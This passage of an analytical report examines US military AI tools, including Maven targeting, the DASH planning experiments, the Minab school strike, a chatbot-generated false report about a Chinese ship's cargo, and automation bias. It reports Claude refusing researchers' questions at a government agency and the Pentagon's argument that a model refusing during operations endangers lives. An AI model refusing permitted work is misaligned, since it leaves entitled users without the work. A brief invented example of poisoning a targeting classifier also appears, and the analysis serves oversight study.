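The total averages about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's rate. If staffs using Maven really can process 5,000 targets in a day, the software did not limit the campaign. The limit was more likely aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets, and faster software would not have eased any of these.

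Estimates of the gain also conflict. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If US forces came anywhere near half that tempo in 2003, before Maven existed, they did not need Maven to do more than a tenth of it. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a claim about how much a staff of a given size can do.

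Planners took up language models only recently, judging by the Pentagon's usage figures. Peak daily usage rose by 4,425 per cent during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that these models read and write. If that was the new peak, the earlier one was about 440 million. Many staffs were therefore still learning what the tools do well during the war.

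### Measured benefits

The best-known measurement compares staff sizes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, a figure CSET also gives, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. A reduction that large is probably real, but the exercises had no real enemy jamming communications links. The figure of 20 may also leave out people elsewhere who maintain the software and prepare its data.

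The US Air Force compared people and machines more directly in a series of 2025 experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first, in April, officers and software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building small programs for battle management, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

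Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in August, AI software produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War said the software was as accurate as people, though only 70 per cent of one program's recommendations were valid. It said one change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

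An officer who spent one minute checking each of the 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. At 70 per cent validity, 1,800 of them would be invalid. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions and the officer would look at only the top few, so the quality of the ranking would matter as much as the quality of the plans.

General Claude, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), said a person would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were all viable. The article adds that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an Air Force press release that said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

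In the September experiment, the programs drafted whole courses of action, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes, in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

Comparing the best program with typical human planners slightly overstates the machines' advantage. Suppose five programs each wrote 30 plans, and each had a 90 per cent chance of getting any plan right. The highest score among the five would average about 96 per cent. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the task may explain part of it. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the scenario combined several services and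 domains in a way that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, so the human planners were working outside their routine.

DASH is good evidence that software can draft workable tactical plans much faster than people. It is weaker evidence of how those plans would fare in war, because a plan that is valid on paper can still fail against an enemy who reacts to it. The plans were also only tactical. A campaign plan for a theatre involves political aims and allies, which a check of fuel and routes doesn't cover.

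### Office chatbots and theatre plans

Far more people use AI at the Pentagon for office work than for targeting. They mainly use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, and 1.5 million by June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, calculates that the June figure is about 43 per cent of the department's 3.5 million employees. These figures count users and don't show how often each person uses the tools or for what.

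Michael said a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Another official said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Neither claim comes with an independent check of the result, and Rogelberg writes that the quality of the work is still an open question. Canter warns that uneven adoption will cause staffs to fall out of step because their teams will work at very different speeds.

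Thunderforge is closer to campaign planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 and chose the company Scale AI to lead it. The plan was to give Indo-Pacific Command and European Command AI agents that would help planners draft courses of action and test them in simulated wars. The announcement is evidence of the contract and its aim, but it doesn't show that either command now plans campaigns this way. The South Korean defence researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) conclude in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes the technical maturity of other tools of this type hard to assess.

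The Pentagon's newer planning projects are equally hard to judge. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of Agent Network and the other priority projects, and had said nothing about their status.

Maven is much further along. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related system that coordinates strikes. In March, Pentagon leaders ordered that Maven become a permanent programme, with its own budget line, by the end of September 2026. From 1 October, the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level of the commands it listed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

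### Dependence on a few suppliers

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed a second kind of dependence, in which a military can lose a working tool because of a disagreement with the company that makes it. When they fell out in early 2026 over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon had no ready substitute on its classified networks. "We were single-threaded on one vendor", Michael said in remarks quoted by CSIS, adding that he couldn't simply switch to other models because fitting them into protected systems takes a lot of work. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support the war in Iran after the talks had collapsed.

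The Pentagon concluded that a supplier's restrictions are themselves a danger. It told a federal appeals court that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court found this concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. But the order to remove Claude came from the government, and a staff that has built its work around a model faces the same disruption whether the company withdraws it or the government bans it.

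In August 2026, a California judge struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The appeals court upheld the other on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The same day, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

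On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, which made it less dependent on any one company. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not add testers to match, so it now has less capacity to examine each model.

Adding more models also would not reduce the dependence on Palantir, because they would run on Maven. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Stanley said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. That saves staff from copying data between programs, but it leaves fewer alternatives if Maven goes down. All the models also need secure computers, and Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. A shortage of computing power in a long war could slow every supplier's model at once.

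### When use becomes over-reliance

A military staff over-relies on an AI tool when it could not detect the tool's failure in time or could not work around it, regardless of how often it uses the tool. A staff might draft every tanker schedule with AI without over-relying on it, provided the staff notices when the fuel doesn't add up and can redo the schedule in a spreadsheet if the software crashes. A staff that consults a model only once a month about an enemy's intentions is over-reliant if it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

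Detecting errors takes time, and Maven's main benefit is that fewer people can handle more targets. If a headquarters has to handle 1,000 targets in a day and each staff member works 12 hours, a staff of 2,000 can spend 24 working hours on each target, while a staff of 20 has about 14 minutes for everything, including any check of the software. Central Command surely had more than 20 people on the job, and some targets need little checking. But at least one grave error went uncaught on the first day, when a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

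The evidence is mixed on how well US forces could work around an AI failure. Half of Maven's users joined after January 2026, so many of them were doing their jobs without it less than a year ago and presumably still could. That ability fades as officers move on and their replacements learn only the new way. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that AI tools become normal as they spread through a military, and that speed may displace human consideration. Retiring older systems is harder to reverse than losing a habit, because a staff can relearn a manual method in weeks but can't quickly rebuild a database that no one has maintained.

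The public record therefore shows that US forces use AI very heavily and that some conditions favour over-reliance, but it contains no direct measurement of over-reliance. The Pentagon could measure it in an exercise by planting false labels among the real ones and counting how many the staff catch at wartime speed. It could then switch Maven off halfway through and count how many targets the same people can still handle the next day.

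## When do AI planning tools fail?

Engineers call a system brittle when it works well in familiar conditions but fails sharply in unfamiliar ones. People also do worse as conditions get harder, but they often notice that they are struggling. An analyst looking at a blurred shape will usually report that the image is poor, whereas a classifier may label a fuel truck as a missile launcher with no warning. Many classifiers add a confidence score, but they learn to produce it from the same training examples as their labels, so it can be high for an object that resembles nothing in those examples.

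### Conditions the software has not met

A classifier learns whatever pattern separates its training examples, which may not be the pattern its designers intended. If every launcher in the examples stands on desert sand, the classifier may rely on the sand and miss a launcher in a snowy forest.

Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) and its sister publication Air Force Times both report these figures, but neither gives the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, so the comparison is incomplete. Maven may well have improved since 2024.

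The United States and China last fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, so a war between them would be largely unfamiliar. Developers can collect plenty of peacetime data, such as photographs of Chinese launchers and the tracks of ships, but forces behave differently in war. Merchant ships that broadcast their positions in peacetime might switch off their transmitters. Militaries also reserve some radar signals for wartime, and American software would have to process those signals for the first time in battle.

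### Old data, deception and broken links

Software can fail even in familiar conditions if its data are out of date. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Missing data are harder to notice than old data, because someone can question the date on an old entry but may not know that a clinic exists if the database has no entry for it.

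An enemy can also make the data wrong on purpose, and camouflage, the oldest method, still works. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate for small drones, so it is weak evidence about Maven, but it comes from a battlefield where both sides work hard to hide.

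Data poisoning happens while the software is still learning. Suppose a Chinese unit knows that American developers train a classifier on satellite images. For a year, it paints blue squares on the roofs of buses but never on launchers. American analysts correctly label the buses as civilian, and the classifier learns that a blue square means "not a launcher". When war begins, the unit paints blue squares on its launchers, so the classifier mistakes them for something else. Checking the labels would not have exposed the trick, because they were all correct.

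The example is invented, but PLA writers already worry about poisoned data in their own systems.

A planning tool can also fail when it loses communications and stops receiving new reports, even if its software is sound. Its map may still show each ship at its last detected position. A warship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of that position after an hour, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After two hours, the area is four times as large. If the display doesn't show the age of each report, an officer may plan a strike on a position the ship has already left.

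Language models can fail even without enemy interference, because they sometimes invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test published in April 2025, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they made up answers up to 94 per cent of the time. These rates probably overstate the danger for a military staff in 2026, because the tested models are now old and a planning tool can search real documents instead of relying on a model's training, though it can still misread them.

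Models can also give conflicting answers to the same question. They usually choose each word partly at random, so an officer who asks twice may get two different plans. Asking again is useful for collecting ideas but is a poor way to confirm an answer, because the model may repeat the same mistake.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real missile launchers. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. It raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts are correct.

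The false alarms outnumber the correct alerts because other objects outnumber launchers 99 to 1. If *p* is the share of objects that are launchers, *d* the share of launchers detected and *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, the share of alerts that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the enemy hides its launchers better and puts out decoys, so that detection falls to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate rises to 10 per cent.

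| | Before the decoys | With the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 60 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 |
| Total alerts | 585 | 1,050 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 6% |
| Share of all objects labelled correctly | 95% | 90% |

The last row shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. Overall accuracy drops by only five points, but false alarms double and missed launchers quadruple. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate.

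False alarms also use up analysts' time. If checking an alert takes five minutes, they need about 49 hours of work to find 90 launchers when there are no decoys, and more than 87 hours to find 60 once the decoys appear.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If a radar with the same error rates checked the first 585 alerts, and its mistakes were independent of the camera's, it would confirm 81 launchers and about 25 false alarms, so about 77 per cent of the confirmed alerts would be right. With the decoys in place, only 27 per cent would be right, and the two sensors together would find just 36 of the 100 launchers. A decoy built to fool both sensors would make the results even worse, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

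### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike was the worst known American error of the campaign, and it did not involve a rare object or a decoy.

Sources give different death tolls. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. According to the television station KEYT, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. That would make 182, close to the figure of about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End,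 Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall separating the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, the Los Angeles Times reports, but in a system not connected to the main database that supplies target information. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years late. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which also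 reports that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency that keeps the target data.

The site therefore went into Maven as a naval facility and was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow had left less time to finalise targets, and that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

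In another account, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Better software might have saved the school if staff were relying on a warning that never came, but it would have made little difference if they saw one and dismissed it. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings were in a separate program, or if only some of the staff saw them.

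In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blame people for the strike. They say analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school, and that AI might have caught both. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Software can also compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but nobody has established whether Central Command asked for such a comparison.

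The role of language models is just as uncertain. Military Times writes that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but does not connect Claude to the decision on Minab. On the available evidence, people mislabelled the site years earlier. Maven may then have moved it up the target list, and Maven's speed left less time for anyone to question the label.

### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

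The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March. KEYT reports that the findings reached Central Command in April, and in May Admiral Cooper told Congress the inquiry was "coming to an end". In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate defence bills contain language intended to force its release. On 26 November, after the 3 November elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

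Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame onto or away from the software. In September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran publicly concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new features had caught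 some anomalies, but did not say how many.

A checker of this kind can be useful even if most of its alerts are false, because a false alarm that delays a strike does far less harm than one that adds a target to the list. Suppose 5 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian sites, and the checker catches 4 of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It raises about 54 alerts, and only 4 are right. An analyst who spends half an hour on each alert needs 27 hours, which is little work for avoiding four strikes on civilian sites.

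The changes do not fix one cause of the Minab strike. Maven cannot correct the authoritative database, so a wrong entry stays there until a person changes it. Any other system that uses the database will receive the same error.

### Little measurement from the field

Nobody outside the US military can say how often its AI is wrong in combat. The military may not always know either, because it cannot calculate a tool's error rate without recording when it used the tool. After air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*.

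Researchers outside the military have tried to assess AI's effects from casualty records. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, Shabibi (2026) examines Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. Shabibi finds no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm, and claims in the title that harm increased. But the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the list of strikes that used Maven is secret. The analysis therefore does not show that AI made strikes more dangerous, though it is evidence against the promise that AI would make them safer.

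*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza, was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. If that rate was right, a list of 1,000 names would include up to 100 people who were not members.

Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging it to be a threat.

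### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a shape is a truck. Judgement means deciding which goals matter and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that because AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, and an enemy has more reason to attack both.

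Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument helps to sort military tasks by the quality of their data and the clarity of their goals. Automation suits tasks with good data and clear goals, such as scheduling tankers. People and machines should work together when the data are good but the goals are disputed, and people should decide when the data are poor and the goals are disputed. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn most strongly about tasks with clear goals and bad data, because militaries are tempted to automate too early when the goal is clear. Minab comes close to this case, since an instruction to destroy the enemy's naval headquarters is clear, but the target list included a school.

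The launcher detector also depends on judgement. If its designers make it more sensitive, it finds more launchers but also wrongly flags more buses. They have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each launcher found, because data alone can't settle that.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that more data and computing power will not make AI fit for command at any level, tactical or strategic. Machine learning works by induction, or generalising from past cases, but they argue that command requires abduction, in which a person comes up with an explanation for something surprising. For example, an enemy fleet that leaves port without its supply ships may be bluffing, training, or planning to refuel from merchant vessels in a way nobody has tried before. An officer has to think of that last possibility before looking for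 evidence of it.

Recent language models make the tactical part of this claim hard to defend. In the Air Force's September 2025 experiment, the best program produced viable plans far more reliably than people did. A current model can also generate several possible reasons why a fleet might sail without supply ships. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the model is rearranging explanations people have already written, and that it can't reliably identify which one fits. The experiment doesn't rule out that objection, because its planners knew what they were trying to achieve and faced no enemy trying to mislead them.

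Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that human judgement is still necessary has held up better, though language models blur their distinction between prediction and judgement. When a program ranks targets by importance, the ranking reflects somebody's judgement. COA-GPT's designers, for example, chose how many points to deduct for a lost unit. A commander who accepts its ranking accepts that choice, perhaps without knowing it, so a staff can lose track of whose judgement it is relying on.

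The Iran war also supports them on strategy. By July, Admiral Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list, but O'Connor writes that Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Leaders could not learn from faster targeting which targets, if any, would have ended the war.

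### People make mistakes too

Judging AI's role in these failures requires a comparison with staffs that work without it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who had no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

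Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, made a point similar to O'Connor's. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same error faster. He cares more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine made the decision.

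Software errors spread differently from human ones. Twenty analysts in twenty headquarters tend to make different mistakes, and one may catch what another missed. If all twenty use the same model and it misreads a certain kind of roof, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. The people reviewing the model's output often fail to catch such errors, for reasons that have to do with trust.

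### Testing and fallback

Militaries can partly limit these failures. Testers can try a detector in fog and against decoys and tell commanders where it stops working, but they cannot test it against tricks the enemy has kept secret. Developers can retrain a model on new images once a war begins, but people have to label those images first, and the enemy may have altered the scenes they show.

A staff can prepare fallback procedures without knowing how the software will fail. It can keep recent copies of its data on local computers, mark each report with its age and practise planning by hand. Planning by hand is slower than using the software, especially for a staff that never practises.

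Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a tool fails less than 1 per cent of the time, because a tool that fails at that rate still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. To be equally confident that it fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, they need about 3,000. They have to repeat the trials for each condition that matters, such as night or jamming, because a tool that passes in one may fail in another.

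In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing cut from 94 people to about 45. He also dismantled most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. According to the Los Angeles Times, Central Command's team went from 10 people to 1, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and one might not have caught the error.

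The Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements, as Kane and Chaudhry note. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning proof that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to provide it. The memorandum also repeated Hegseth's demand for new models within a month. To finish in that time, a team that needed 3,000 trials in each of five conditions would have to run 500 a day, then start again when the next model arrived.

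## Do commanders and analysts trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of one, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. It causes errors of commission, where people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where they miss something the machine did not flag. For example, an officer might order a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a launcher, or an analyst might overlook a launcher because the software did not draw a box around it.

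Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this. The US Navy's inquiry described a narrower mistake, in which crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. On either account, the crew would have done better to trust the ship's system.

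The same staff can trust machines too little in one task and too much in another. They might redo a reliable computer-generated tanker schedule by hand, then accept a chatbot's guess about the enemy's intentions. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would fix only the second mistake.

### What a deferential reviewer costs

Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks each one against the original images catches 80 of the wrong ones, while one who defers to the software catches 20. A third, who distrusts the software, catches 95 but also rejects 300 of the 900 sound recommendations.

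| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations approved | Sound recommendations rejected | Share of approved recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks independently | 20 | 0 | 2.2% |
| Defers to the software | 80 | 0 | 8.2% |
| Distrusts the software | 5 | 300 | 0.8% |

All three reviewers are humans in the loop, so a spokesman could truthfully say that a person approved every strike. A commander who looked only at output would probably prefer the second reviewer. If an independent check takes ten minutes and a glance takes one, the careful reviewer needs 167 hours for the list and the deferential reviewer needs 17.

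Better software does not always solve this. Suppose the careful reviewer misses 20 per cent of the software's wrong recommendations, so he approves 20 out of 100. An update then cuts the wrong recommendations to 30, but he now sees so few mistakes that he stops looking for them and misses 80 per cent. He approves 24 wrong recommendations, four more than before the update. These numbers are invented, but research supports the general idea. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and her co-authors, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when their software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

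### Why people stop checking

Militaries buy this software partly so that people can stop doing some of the thinking. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example where this is plainly right. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from a carrier by catapult, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than even an elite pilot can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. Trusting the computer is reasonable here because the task is narrow and physical and the Navy has repeated it a great many times, whereas chatbots have no comparable record of assessing a ship's cargo.

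A heavy workload makes unjustified trust more likely because checking is usually the easiest task to drop. An analyst with forty items in the queue can skip checking the original image without anyone noticing, but can't skip writing the report. Time pressure has a similar effect, and faster tools can add to that pressure. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Once a supervisor knows a report takes twenty minutes to write, the analyst no longer has the hours the software saved to use for checking.

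Screen design also affects how much people rely on the machine. Boxes around the objects a classifier has found draw the eye away from the rest of the picture. A ranked list encourages people to start at the top and stop when they have enough. A chatbot can answer a question about a document in a tidy paragraph, so the user has to make a separate effort to open the document. Adding an explanation may not help. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

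Finally, people lose skills they don't practise, and an analyst who has rarely built a target file by hand is less likely to notice when one looks odd. In the US military, this problem predates AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early days, says targeting withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Already in 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs, The Decoder reports. The field therefore had too few people able to challenge Maven's output when the system was introduced.

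### The Chinese ship

The best-known article on misplaced trust in military AI is *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

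The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related, according to the summary in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable.

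They did so in this case. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials took a closer look at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board, and they called off the operation. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not establish what it was carrying. A source called the report "entirely false", referring to the cargo. CNN also quotes the remark that it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

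### How well established is the story?

CNN relied on four unnamed sources. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the boarding party detail to only two of them, while Ynet attributes it to all four. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

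The many other press accounts retell CNN's story, so they don't corroborate it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, also relies on CNN, even though the newspaper had strong reason to look for more evidence. Some retellings also exaggerate. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes the ship's cargo as "nuclear arms", whereas CNN's sources spoke of components.

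The closest thing to an official response came from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both this episode and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The senators cite "a public report" and call the error a "potential" hallucination, so their letter does not confirm the story. All three hold senior positions on the committees that oversee intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. They probably would not have based a letter on a story they knew to be false, but that is weak evidence that it is true.

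The accounts differ on how the chatbot got the secret intelligence, which affects the blame. The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed it in, while Hindustan Times writes that the chatbot combined the secret and public material. If the chatbot could search secret files, it was presumably a government system approved for that purpose. Pasting secrets into a commercial product, however, would have been a serious security breach as well as an analytical mistake. CNN could not determine which kind of tool it was, but a former senior official said the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones.

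### Automation bias or poor analysis?

Calling the analyst's mistake automation bias requires knowing what the analyst could have checked. If the manifest plainly listed pump parts and the analyst never opened it, the label fits. If it listed an item with both civilian and nuclear uses, a person working without the chatbot might have reached the same conclusion. TechRadar notes that there is no information on which checks anyone applied or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

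US officials made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when they insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients. AI may mainly have made the 2026 report faster to write and more polished. An analyst who had to write it without AI might have gone back to the manifest for details and noticed the problem, though many people copy out their own mistakes without noticing.

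The commanders made a different mistake. They apparently did not know that a machine had produced the finding, since officials discovered this only during the late check. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work in a familiar format, which is not automation bias in the strict sense. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped, because they had no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

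A human check stopped the operation, but none of the accounts explains why officials decided to look again. If a procedure required a second look before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though only just in time. If it happened only because one officer was curious, the next false report may get further. Outlook India, citing one of CNN's sources, reports that similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

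### What experiments have found

Researchers can test for automation bias more directly in an experiment, because they know the right answer and can attribute the same advice to a person or a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran such an experiment in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They used representative samples from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and samples of city-dwellers from China and Russia.

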